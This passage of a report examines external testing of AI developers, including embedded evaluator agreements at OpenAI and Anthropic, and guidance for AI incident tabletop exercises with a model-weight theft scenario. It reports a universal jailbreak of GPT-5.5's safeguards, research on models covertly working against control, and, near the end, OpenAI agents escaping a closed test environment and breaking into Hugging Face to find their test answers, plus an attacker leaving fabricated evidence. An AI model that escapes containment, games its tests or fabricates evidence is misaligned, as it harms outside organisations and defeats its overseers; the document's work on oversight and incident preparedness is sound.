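In these arrangements, the company usually decides whom to admit and what they may examine, and often has a say in what they publish. How much this matters depends on the purpose of the testing. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists protecting against blind spots and helping to validate safety claims among the benefits of outside assessments. A company that only wants to find its blind spots needs skilled testers, and it hardly matters who picked them. To validate its safety claims, it also needs the public to trust that the testers could have reported failure.

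A dispute over GPT-5.5 in April 2026 shows the difference. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK institute found a universal jailbreak of the model's safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks after six hours of expert work. OpenAI made changes and said its own outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked all verified high-severity jailbreaks of this kind, but the institute could not properly run the tests it needed to verify that version. Transformer accepted that the new safeguards might be sound and that OpenAI's monitoring and account bans gave extra protection, but objected that a company was "grading its own homework" and had no duty to act on the institute's findings.

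That objection is strong. The joint work of 2025 was persuasive mainly because the testers retested after each repair. In the GPT-5.5 case they found a serious weakness, which suggests that company-approved testers can be effective. But while the public has independent evidence of the weakness, it has only OpenAI's assurance, backed by testers the company engaged itself, that the repair worked.

Developers can also control what outside testers publish, so readers can't tell what is missing. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, said in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, OpenAI said that it reports outside testers' findings in its system cards, the documents it publishes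 about its models, "where possible and relevant", which leaves OpenAI to decide what is relevant.

Government testers can also be subject to outside influence. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), CAISI added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic had been renegotiated to reflect the Commerce secretary's directives and the president's AI plan. The wider coverage is welcome, but the scope of government testing can change with the government's priorities.

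### Embedded assessors

In autumn 2026 both companies addressed some of these objections by letting outside evaluators work on their premises. This followed a series of incidents in which AI agents got out of control, including an attack by OpenAI's systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught that incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants to do this work, but the incident's timing supports its argument.

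Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". Sizov's Ukrainian article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) reports that the six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

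On 16 November OpenAI followed with four groups, which it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of them have described their terms in detail. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) covers a project on whether models covertly work against attempts to control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* covers a review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes further terms from Apollo.

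| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and length | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | Six weeks from early December |
| What the company may remove from a report | Only narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
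| Other limits on publication | Anthropic has no veto | Anything learned from employees needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What evaluators may reveal about the limits | Whether they think a removal was justified | How removals or a refused confirmation affect their conclusions | What access they requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected their conclusions |

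These terms are clearly better than an agreement that lets a communications team approve the text. Readers will at least learn that something is missing and how much the evaluators think it matters. Transluce will also give its complete report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so OpenAI's managers can't keep an awkward finding from the people who oversee them. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends.

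The OpenAI agreements fall short of the "employee-like access" that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised in September. Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks interviews matter because employees "tell you what you’re missing". OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

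The other two groups, METR and Goodfire, have different roles. METR recently found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring of AI agents, and the company widened the monitoring. METR will now look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than assessment. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but Goodfire declined.

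*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) raises concerns about METR's independence that better publication terms wouldn't resolve. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges also considers METR understaffed and points out that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. Anthropic considers evaluators independent if they hold no equity in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally, but an evaluator could meet those criteria and still hesitate to embarrass a friend. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but METR is there by invitation, without the legal authority those examiners have.

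Apollo Research accepts part of this criticism. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. The four projects at OpenAI also focus on how models behave and how well the company monitors them. As announced, none of the projects includes a human intruder trying to copy the model weights, so they don't show how OpenAI's blue team would handle the kind of attack that SpecterOps simulates.

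## Designing and running an industry tabletop exercise

A tabletop exercise lets a developer see how its staff would handle a theft of model weights without giving anyone access to the weights. Because the theft is hypothetical, the quality of the exercise depends mostly on the script and how the facilitator uses it. CISA's first AI exercise is a good example to learn from because the agency later published its scenario.

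### CISA's first AI exercise

The four-hour exercise at Microsoft's offices in Reston took place on 13 June 2024. CISA wanted to look beyond conventional incidents and work out what companies and government could tell each other about an AI incident, how they should make contact and where they could work together. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists four objectives for this exercise and its successor:

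1. Explore what the participants could share about an incident in an AI-enabled system.
2. Examine how companies respond to an AI incident that unfolds in several stages.
3. Find weaknesses in the response plans, information sharing and resilience of both industry and government.
4. Assess what government, industry and international partners can do, need and want first when they share information and work together.

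Three of the four mention information sharing, and the design reflects this. The participants also needed a common vocabulary. Clayton Romans of CISA told CyberScoop that part of the task was "establishing the lexicon" with companies new to the field (*CISA leads first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity*).

In the scenario, attackers get past an AI defence agent that an organisation has customised for its email system, according to Washington Technology's *CISA conducts AI-driven cyber tabletop exercise with government and industry* (2024). The events are split into three modules and include a phishing alert, a newly retrained AI mail filter, a flood of phishing mail and a fake update of an open-source language model. The players also discover poisoned training data and leaked documents.

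The table shows how a facilitator could turn these events into questions. The questions and outcomes are examples that fit CISA's objectives, not CISA's wording.

| Event in the scenario | A question for the players | A useful outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A phishing alert arrives | Who tells the team that runs the AI filter? | A named person in each team |
| The organisation has just retrained the filter | Could you go back to the old version tonight, and who would approve it? | A tested way back, or an admission that there is none |
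| Phishing mail floods in | What do you do before you know whether the retraining failed or someone attacked it? | A temporary measure that makes sense in both cases |
| Someone has issued a fake update of the language model | Which of your systems installed it, and who else uses that model? | A list of systems and a warning to other users |
| Poisoned training data and leaked documents come to light | What do you keep as evidence, and what do you tell the government? | A preserved copy of the data and a message that officials can act on |

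The story works because its early events are ambiguous. A flood of phishing mail just after a retraining could be a coincidence, a botched update or sabotage, and the players have to act before they can tell which. This is realistic, because AI systems are so complicated that finding out why one failed can take weeks, according to *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026), a set of slides from In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies. Brennen therefore wants every AI system to have a plan for short-term containment during those weeks, written before the system goes into use.

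Players who suspect a malfunction first also have some statistical support. In-Q-Tel analysed 169 publicly reported AI incidents from 1988 to 2021, and 95% of them involved no attacker. But the incidents predate today's AI assistants and include discrimination and user error as well as security failures, so they are weak evidence of how often a mail filter fails because of an attack.

### Officials who have heard nothing

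In most tabletops everyone hears every inject, so participants don't have to pass information to each other. The lawyer learns about the phishing email at the same moment as the analyst. The group can easily conclude that it shared information well, although the facilitator supplied all of it.

CISA's planners avoided this by keeping some government participants out of the first two modules. These officials joined for the third, after the incident had occurred, so the companies had to work with people who hadn't followed the scenario. A company that had said in module one that it "would share indicators with government" now had an official asking it what had happened.

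An organiser who copies this device can also measure how much information the briefing passes on. Suppose the players know eight important facts by the end of the second module, such as the version of the filter and the time of the first alert. After the briefing, the newcomers write down what they understood and what they would do next. If only four of the eight facts appear, the note-takers can ask why the others are missing. The companies may have withheld a fact on purpose, forgotten it, or disagreed about whether it was true, and each reason calls for a different remedy.

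The drawback is that busy officials have to wait outside. CISA's *Exercise Planner Handbook* (2021) has a standard four-hour agenda in which the third module begins two hours and forty minutes after the welcome. The organiser can use that time to give the officials their own part of the scenario, such as complaints from two other victims. They then arrive with information the companies need, and the briefing becomes an exchange. It also helps not to announce their arrival, since companies that expect to give a briefing will prepare one.

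A firm can use this technique without a government's involvement. For example, the firm whose assistant leaked the price list could ask the supplier's engineer to wait in another room until someone in the exercise thinks to call her. If nobody does, the firm has found a gap in its plan.

### Start with the objectives

*Effective steps to cyber exercise creation*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), advises organisers to set objectives before writing the scenario. It also requires the organisation to have a response plan already, because without one there is nothing to test. A company with no plan for responding to the theft of model weights should hold a workshop to write one and exercise it later.

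An objective should set a test that the organisation could fail, such as "find out whether the person on duty at night has the authority to stop a transfer of weights, and knows it". An objective like "improve collaboration on AI incidents" is hard to fail. The UK Government's *Government Cyber Security Policy* says that the scenario may focus on one system, but the exercise should test the organisation's response rather than the strength of the system. A purple-team exercise is the place to test whether the mail filter would have missed the scenario's phishing email.

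CISA's handbook assumes at least three months of preparation, while Grance and colleagues consider one month enough for a simple exercise. CISA's timetable runs as follows:

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| Three months before | The planning team agrees on the objectives |
| Two and a half months before | It chooses the scenario and the format |
| Six to eight weeks before | It picks facilitators and note-takers and reviews the questions |
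| Five to seven weeks before | Management sends the invitations |
| Two weeks before | The team makes a final check, with no major changes afterwards |
| Three to four weeks after | The planners draft the after-action report |
| Five to six weeks after | A meeting settles the remedies, their owners and the deadlines |
| Up to two weeks later | The planners finish and distribute the report |

CISA wrote its exercise guidance for general use, and AI companies may find the process slow. A supplier can replace a model twice in three months, so an engineer should recheck the scenario's technical facts in the last few days before the exercise, even if the storyline hasn't changed.

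CISA also advises that planners should not be players, because they know the scenario in advance. This is a problem for a small developer where only one engineer understands how the company stores its weights, since that engineer is needed to both plan and play. The engineer is probably more useful as a player, and an outside specialist can check the script instead.

### One decision for each inject

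NCSC wants planners to know what each inject is for and what action it should prompt. *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (2026) explains that some injects only supply information players will need later, while others require a product such as a situation report for management. An inject that requires action should involve only one decision. If players have to decide at the same time whether to switch off the assistant, inform the customers and call the supplier, they tend to discuss the easiest decision, and the note-takers can't tell whether they avoided the others or ran out of time.

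In the facilitator's copy, an inject can take five lines:

- News: what the players learn, from whom and at what time in the story.
- Decision: the choice they face, and who ought to make it.
- Expected action: what the written plan requires.
- Withheld: what they don't know, and what they would have to do to find out.
- Time: how long they have.

The "withheld" line needs the most thought. NCSC recommends warning participants that they will have to decide on incomplete information, as they would early in a real incident. Planners should choose deliberately what to withhold and prepare for the obvious questions. If a player asks how much data left the network, "I don't know" from the facilitator sounds like an omission in the script. The facilitator could instead say, "You can find that out from your logs in three hours. Do you wait?", which makes the player decide whether to act without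 the answer.

Grance and colleagues warn that players given a long, detailed scenario often spend their time dissecting it instead of meeting the objectives. NCSC suggests telling participants not to "fight the scenario" even if they find it unrealistic. That rule is sensible during play, but the note-taker should record the objection. If an engineer insists that nobody could copy the weights from one machine because the company splits them across several, the company needs to know whether the engineer or the scenario is wrong.

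NCSC also advises starting every message with the word "exercise" three times and the name of the exercise, so that nobody mistakes it for a real incident. At an AI company, a software agent may also monitor the security mailbox and could respond to an invented theft by locking real accounts, so it is safer to hand out injects on paper or through a separate channel.

### How much time pressure

CISA's handbook describes a tabletop as stress-free and encourages players to take their time. The exercise can succeed even if the group doesn't finish every item. Exercises for students often add time pressure instead. In *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (2026), participants have about 90 minutes to rank and resolve several simultaneous incidents, to reflect the pace of real incident response.

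Different decisions need different amounts of discussion time. If a choice would take minutes in reality, such as whether to cut off an account, the organiser learns very little from a relaxed half-hour conversation about it. Deciding whether to warn customers deserves longer, because the reasons matter as much as the answer. A facilitator can set ten minutes for one inject and thirty for the next. Injects can also move the story forward, so that a group works through weeks of an incident in a few hours.

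Time also limits how much each participant can say. CISA's standard agenda runs 240 minutes, of which 170 go to the three modules and the rest to the welcome, breaks and debrief. If the 50 people at the first AI exercise had shared 170 minutes equally, each would have had 3.4 minutes to speak.

### Notes, debrief and report

The facilitator can't both run the discussion and record it. CISA's *Facilitator / Evaluator Handbook* (2020) lists five things for separate note-takers to record about each decision: who made it, what it was, what triggered it, how the group reached it, and what came of it, including who will carry out any solution and by when. Note-takers should not prompt players or answer their questions. Grance and colleagues recommend preparing the evaluation criteria before the exercise so that note-takers know what to listen for.

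People are most likely to skip the line "How the group reached it." If the report records only that "The company decided to inform the regulator," the decision looks like a success. A fuller entry, such as "The lawyer proposed informing the regulator, two engineers objected, and the group moved on when the chief executive nodded," shows that the decision depended on who was in the room.

Right after the last inject, the players hold a short debrief, often called a hot wash. They discuss whether they met the objectives, what went well, which gaps they found and what should happen next. CISA allows twenty minutes for this, then half an hour for the facilitators and note-takers to meet alone. In that meeting they settle conflicting accounts, and each person names three strengths and three weaknesses. The private session is worth keeping because people are more willing to criticize senior staff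 there, for example by saying that the head of security didn't know the plan.

Participants' impressions are a weak measure of how good an exercise was, because people can enjoy it and learn from it without responding any faster in the next incident. *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (2024), a review of the research, found six papers on evaluating the exercise itself. In two of these, the evaluation consisted of trainees' reflections and a discussion with the designers and facilitators afterwards.

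For the after-action report, the note-takers compare what the players said with the written plan and trace each problem to its cause. If nobody knew how to reach the cloud provider at night, the cause could be a missing number, a number that only one person has, or a contract without night-time support. Under CISA's timetable, the final report can arrive eight weeks after the exercise, so the organiser should tell the owner of any urgent gap on the same day. NCSC asks organisations to carry out the recommendations before their next exercise, since otherwise they will find the same gaps again.

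### Discussion questions or forced decisions

Asking participants "How would you tell your customers?" produces very different results from telling them to "Write the first three sentences to your customers; you have ten minutes," even though both prompts address the same problem.

Open questions suit people who hardly know each other, because competitors can answer in general terms without revealing much and lawyers have less to object to. Players can also raise issues the planners hadn't thought of, which a forced choice between two options would prevent. Discussion was probably the right choice for most of the day in Reston, a first meeting of companies and agencies that wanted to learn how the others worked.

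Making players decide shows whether they can do what they describe. A group that has to write to customers, rather than just say it would inform them promptly, needs to know which customers the leak affected and who is authorized to sign the message. Someone can then compare it with the contract. However, a decision rushed in ten minutes may show only that the group needed more time, and a group that knows it is being graded may choose the answer it thinks the planners want.

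The formats combine well. Secure Community Network's *What to Expect Guide* (2024) gives players questions to discuss and "key tasks" to complete in each module. In-Q-Tel goes further with a 60-minute role-play built around decisions. In one scenario, a data scientist finds bias in a deepfake detection tool just as officials are relying on it to judge a video with grave geopolitical consequences. Withdrawing the tool and trusting it can both cause harm. A 2014 paper listed in the research review argues for more problems of this kind, with no obvious solution.

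A company running an exercise with only its own staff should spend most of the time making decisions. The staff already know each other, and if they only discuss the plan, they can go on believing that it works.

### One room or several teams

CISA's handbook describes two formats. In a plenary, all players form one group, which works best for 25 to 30 people and needs only one facilitator and one or two note-takers. In a multi-table exercise, each organisation or profession sits at its own table, ideally with its own facilitator and note-taker, and reports back to the others. Staffing five tables of ten players this way would take ten people, plus a lead facilitator.

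A single room is cheaper and gives everyone the same information. It suits exercises meant to teach participants what the others do. Grance and colleagues recommend seating participants away from their teammates, so that they think independently and meet people from other parts of the organisation.

Separate teams give more people a chance to speak and show whether messages get through. If the engineers can reach the executives only by written message, the organiser can see how long a warning takes to arrive and what detail it loses. For example, "we can't rule out that some weights have left" may reach the executives as "no evidence of theft", an error the engineer would have corrected if everyone had been in one room.

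Grance and colleagues advise exercising senior and operational staff separately first, then together. The British government's policy uses a similar division into strategic, managerial and operational levels, and requires public bodies to involve senior decision-makers, including board members, in their exercise programmes. CISA's use of late-arriving officials is a compromise between the formats, since the organiser needs only one extra room and tests only the most important message.

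### A scenario: suspected theft of model weights

AI developers have good reason to rehearse for this theft. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company designed its original policy to require stricter safeguards for more capable models, for example against the theft of weights. An earlier version of the policy also committed the company to developing internal safety procedures for incident scenarios. These commitments cover safeguards and written procedures, so outsiders can't tell from them whether staff have practised.

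In this invented scenario, a developer plans to release its strongest model on Tuesday. The model's weights take up 1,200 gigabytes. The players are the duty manager, the heads of security and engineering, a lawyer, a press officer and the chief executive. A security engineer from the company's cloud provider waits outside. The objective is to find out what each person has the authority to stop, and how little evidence they need to do so.

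| Inject | Decision it forces | What the players don't know | Sign of a weak answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Friday, 21:40. An employee's account has copied 400 gigabytes of the weights to a company machine that has no reason to hold them. The copying continues, and the employee doesn't pick up the phone. (10 minutes) | Does the duty manager close the weights store, which would also halt the last safety tests before the release? | Whether a colleague asked for the copy | "We would escalate this", with no name and nothing about the copying |
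| 2. Saturday, 01:00. The same machine was in contact with an unknown outside address on Thursday from 20:00 to 20:50. The AI model that the investigators use to read logs refuses to continue. (15 minutes) | May the investigators give the company's logs to another model, and which one? | How much data left on Thursday | A substitute that nobody has tried, or "we'd read them by hand" with no idea how long that takes |
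| 3. Saturday, 10:00. The cloud provider's engineer comes in. She has heard nothing and has ten minutes. (20 minutes, including preparation) | What do the players ask her to do first? | Her company deletes its network records after 48 hours | A long account of the night that ends without a request |
| 4. Monday, 08:30. A journalist has heard that the model is for sale and sends a fragment. It could come from the new weights or from an older model that outside testers have had. (30 minutes) | Does the chief executive act as if a thief has the weights? | Where the fragment comes from | "We'd wait for confirmation", with no deadline and no test that would settle it |

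The first inject gets ten minutes because, at ten gigabits a second, the remaining 800 gigabytes would take just under eleven minutes to copy. A group that spends fifteen minutes discussing whether to act has let the copying finish. Brennen lists whether to watch or stop an intruder among the topics a response policy should cover. Watching can reveal who the intruder is and what else they control, but the company can't take back a copy once it has left. A good answer specifies who decides, what happens to the copying in the meantime, and what to do if that person is asleep.

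The contact on Thursday has already happened, whatever the players do on Friday night, so the planners don't have to write two versions of the story. A successful first decision also doesn't end the exercise, because players who stop the copying still don't know whether an earlier copy got out.

The refusal by the investigators' AI model is loosely based on a real case. When an autonomous attacker broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the responders switched midway to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, according to *SEC536* from SANS, a security training company. SANS advises organisations to test such a model before they need one. The attack ran for about four days without human direction, and the attacker left behind partly fabricated evidence. Planners could make the second inject harder by adding a log entry that turns out to be false.

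The third inject contains a trap that players have a fair chance of avoiding. The provider will start deleting Thursday's network records at eight o'clock on Saturday evening, which leaves ten hours to save them. Its engineer doesn't mention this because she doesn't know that Thursday matters. Players can avoid the trap without knowing about it, either by asking her to preserve everything from Thursday onwards or by asking how long the records last. If they use the ten minutes to explain how serious the situation is, they lose the only independent record of how much data went out.

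The last decision, whether to assume theft, has the most serious consequences. If the chief executive assumes theft, the company may have to warn the government about what the model can do, since a thief can run a copy without the original's filters and account bans. The company may also have to postpone the release and face its investors. If the assumption is wrong, the company has caused alarm over an old model. Both choices are defensible. A strong answer includes what evidence would change the decision and when the company will review it.

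The injects take 75 minutes, so the exercise fits into two hours with an introduction and a debrief. The facilitator can reveal what really happened in the debrief, and players may learn the most from an innocent explanation, such as that the employee was making an authorised backup. If the executives then criticise the duty manager for halting the safety tests, everyone in the room will learn not to halt them next time. The players should judge the decision by what the duty manager knew at 21:50.

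### How tabletops go wrong

The most common failure is that everyone recites the written plan, with players saying "we would notify the incident lead, who would convene the response team". CISA's method of comparing the discussion with the written plan can reward this, because a group that repeats a bad plan never deviates from it. NCSC's suggested measures are better, since they include the quality of decisions and the effectiveness of actions as well as adherence to the plan. The facilitator can also remove things the plan depends on, one at a time, for example by saying that the incident lead is on a flight or that the contact list is on the system the company has just shut down. Asking a player to ring the number in the plan takes thirty seconds and often shows whether that step would work.

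Senior people may dominate without meaning to. Once the chief executive has said that the company would obviously stop the copying, the duty manager is unlikely to admit to not knowing how. CISA expects facilitators to control strong personalities, but few will interrupt the person who pays them. It is easier to have everyone write down an answer before anyone speaks, then hear from the most junior person first. If the written answers differ widely, that is a finding, even if the group later agrees.

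Some scenarios make the host look good by casting a brilliant foreign power as the attacker, placing the weak point in an organisation that is absent, and having the host's staff respond well. The problems in CISA's scenario involve a filter that an organisation customised for itself and a fake update of an open-source model. Both are realistic, and nothing suggests that CISA meant to spare the companies in the room, but neither requires a supplier to discuss a failure of its own product. An industry group can correct for this by letting each participant choose the weak point in another participant's part of the scenario.

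A company's choice of scenario can also lead it to overestimate its own readiness. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies are privately working through the political consequences of a catastrophic AI event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. The planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. OpenAI confirmed that its teams hold "preparedness exercises" on a range of scenarios, and Anthropic declined to comment. Preparing for the politics is legitimate, but a scenario that begins after the disaster doesn't test whether the company's own staff would have prevented it.

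Finally, nobody present may have the authority to decide. CISA says that players must be able to speak for their organisation, and "I'd have to check" is a sign that they can't. If the planners failed to invite the right person, they have wasted part of the morning. But if the only person allowed to close the weights store would also be out of reach on a real Friday at 21:40, the exercise has revealed a real weakness in the company's response, and the company should give that authority to whoever is on duty.

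## What industry tabletop exercises have revealed

Organisers of AI tabletop exercises have published scenarios, attendance figures and recommendations, but very little about how well the players did. In July 2026 two AI developers disclosed that models under test had got into the systems of outside organisations, and the companies involved had to respond to real incidents. Their accounts show which problems people had practised and which surprised them.

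### CISA's second exercise and the playbook

CISA's second AI exercise, which Scale hosted, took place in September 2024, three months after the first. The scenario was an AI incident in financial services. This was a sensible choice because a bank faces different decisions from its AI supplier. Before the supplier has confirmed that anything is wrong, the bank may have to decide whether to keep approving payments with a model that an attacker could have tampered with.

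Little else about the exercise is public. Scale wrote of meaningful conversations and best practices but didn't mention any decisions that went badly or any changes the players made to CISA's draft playbook, so outsiders can't tell whether the financial companies and the AI suppliers agreed on who should act first.

Both exercises shaped the playbook, which CISA published in January 2025 to guide companies that provide, develop or adopt AI in sharing information about incidents. It includes checklists of what to report, which are useful because people under pressure leave things out. For example, an employee at the firm that lost its price list might describe the stolen file to CISA but forget to include the version of the assistant, which other companies would need to check their own assistants.

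The playbook is voluntary, and companies face no penalty for ignoring it. This makes it easier for cautious legal departments to accept, but CISA will probably receive the least information from the companies with the most to hide. The playbook covers attacks on AI systems but excludes AI safety, meaning the harm a model may do when nobody has attacked it. That limit was natural for a cybersecurity agency in 2024, but it is poorly suited to the events of 2026, when the attackers were developers' own models.

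The playbook is the main public product of the two exercises, so the best evidence that they were worthwhile would be that companies use it. CISA doesn't appear to have revised it since, and no company appears to have described using it in a real incident. The break-in at Hugging Face was an obvious occasion to use it, but Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions neither CISA nor the playbook. It says the company informed law enforcement and hired forensic specialists. OpenAI's account of its response names the security company CrowdStrike, outside lawyers, two research groups and the affected companies, but no government agency. Either company may have contacted CISA privately.

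### Do AI incidents need their own procedures?

CISA wrote a separate playbook for AI incidents on the assumption that they differ from other security incidents. Participants in its first exercise agreed, telling Axios that a cyberattack on an AI-enabled system would need a different playbook from a typical hack, though the article doesn't specify which steps would have to change.

Joseph Lucas, the practitioner who suspects that existing procedures can adapt to AI, would rather improve detection. He argues that much of the discussion in security is about prevention, but that the larger gains come from assuming an intruder will get in and reducing the time it takes to notice the intrusion, contain it and recover. Scale holds a similar view of the software around a model, where it thinks conventional cybersecurity can contribute most.

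Lucas would expect a company that mishandles an AI incident to do so for familiar reasons, such as an unread alert or a weekend with nobody on call. The participants quoted by Axios would expect even a competent team with working alerts to go wrong, because something about the AI system would make the team's usual procedure ineffective.

CISA's exercises couldn't settle this because neither included a conventional incident for comparison. An organiser could easily arrange one. One group would respond to the theft of a price list through an employee's hacked account, another would respond to the same theft through an AI assistant, and note-takers would record where the two discussions differed. No one seems to have published an exercise like that, so the best available evidence comes from the real incidents of 2026.

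### RAND's exercises with three governments

The most detailed public findings come from exercises in which no companies took part. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions with senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France. The research institute RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. In each session, 15 to 20 officials acted as cabinet ministers in a crisis that unfolded in two turns.

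In the first turn, criminals exploit a fictional AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded the model's developer, so it has some influence over the company. It also has a reason to hesitate, because acting against the developer would mean admitting its own failure and damaging a strategic asset.

In the second turn, a competitor's open-weight model appears with the same abilities and few safeguards. Ministers who had relied on the developer to cut off the criminals' accounts now need another plan, since anyone can run a downloaded copy. Changing one important condition halfway through is a good way to find out what a plan depends on. But the open-weight model always came second, so the sessions can't show how officials would have reacted if they had faced it first.

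The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis. The response was delayed while they debated whether they were facing one or just a worse version of the attacks agencies deal with every week. Shamir and colleagues recommend agreeing on triggers beforehand. A trigger could be crude, such as three hospitals losing their records within a day to attacks that use the same model. Even a badly chosen number would give ministers something to act on or overrule.

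They also depended on the developer's own assessment of how dangerous its model was. Shamir and colleagues think such assessments may be biased, and want governments to build independent technical capacity and to use public funding and purchasing as leverage for more information. The organisers partly guaranteed this result by writing a crisis with no trustworthy independent assessment. It is more informative that senior officials felt unable to judge the risk from what the developer chose to tell them. The UK institute, one of the organisers, evaluates AI models and so has an interest in the recommendation, but the recommendation is still reasonable.

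Some of the smaller findings would be useful to a company too. The officials had no baseline assessment of how exposed their infrastructure was, so they couldn't decide what to protect first. They found specific, practical advice to the most exposed organisations more useful than a general warning or silence. They also had to decide whether to share threat intelligence only with a small group of allies or more widely, including with potential adversaries, which is the same problem Lucas saw in sharing information.

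RAND has run related exercises in the United States. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) summarises four runs of a scenario called "Robot Insurgency", in which the players also represented a government, this time as a simulated committee of the National Security Council. Neither series shows how a developer's engineers, lawyers and executives would behave when officials start asking questions.

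### What AI companies rehearse in private

The private planning Curi described involves developers but concentrates on the politics after a catastrophe. The executives think a catastrophe could start with a swarm of AI agents breaking out of a company's internal tests, or with an outsider finding an unexpected use for a model that is already available. Many people in the industry told Curi they expect a major event within six to twelve months.

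The planners assume that Democrats, strengthened by the midterm elections, would move fast to shut down AI. They also expect obstacles, including an economy that depends heavily on building AI infrastructure and the many open-weight models people have already downloaded. The executives think regulation has no chance of passing now, but want to influence the laws politicians would turn to after a disaster.

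An operational exercise could start with the same breakout and have participants work out who stops the test, who tells the victim and how to confirm that the last agent has stopped. Companies may well run such exercises. OpenAI's "preparedness exercises" sound like tabletops, but the company did not disclose who takes part or what has changed as a result. Curi's article is good evidence that executives worry about the political aftermath, but it provides almost none about how prepared their security teams are.

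### The G7's plan for banks

Finance ministers and central bank governors of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, met in Bangkok on 15 October 2026. Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, announced joint exercises to test how the financial system would cope with AI-driven cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI-attacker mot banker ökar* (Colliander, 2026).

Press reports differ on how far the plan has got. Sellers (2026), in *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm*, reports that the ministers have approved the exercises. Kommersant's *Страны G7 проведут ИИ-стресс-тесты для банков* (2026) reports that they are still discussing the mechanism. Perhaps they have agreed on the idea but not the format. EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) noted on 17 October that officials had announced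 no date. By early December, there was no public sign that an exercise had taken place.

These exercises would differ from CISA's first scenario, which made an AI system the target, because the G7 is concerned with attackers who use AI against banks. A bank could pass such a test by restoring its payments quickly and still not know how to tell whether someone has tampered with its own fraud-detection model. Sellers observes that the planned scenarios closely resemble the cyber catastrophes insurers have modelled for years, which gives some support to Lucas. Banks already know what it means to lose a payment system, and AI may mainly change how quickly and how often that happens.

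The G7 Cyber Expert Group held a cross-border exercise on 18 May 2026. Ten weeks later, the Bank of Canada's *G7 2026 Cross-Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE)* (2026) announced that the exercise had concluded successfully and said it demonstrated the group's commitment to resilience. Banca d'Italia's *G7 Cyber Expert Group* (2026) used almost the same words. An organiser's announcement that its own exercise succeeded gives a bank in another country no findings it can use. For the AI exercises, the G7 could publish one or two measurements without embarrassing any bank, such as how many hours a warning from one regulator took to reach the other six countries.

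Sweden, which isn't in the G7, has taken a different approach. Its financial regulator, Finansinspektionen, has begun an in-depth review of how banks and insurers protect themselves, according to Colliander. A review can check facts that the organizers of a tabletop have to accept from the players, such as whether a bank's back-ups work.

### July 2026: OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment meant to be closed off from the internet. It had switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities. The agents found a way out and broke into Hugging Face, where they expected to find the answers to their test. OpenAI's technical report includes enough dates for readers to trace what its staff knew and when.

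| Date | What OpenAI's staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert showed suspicious activity in the research network, which they traced to a hacking test | The on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop |
| 5 July | An internal software service had crashed, and someone had gained administrator control of it | They took it offline, closed the gaps they knew of and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
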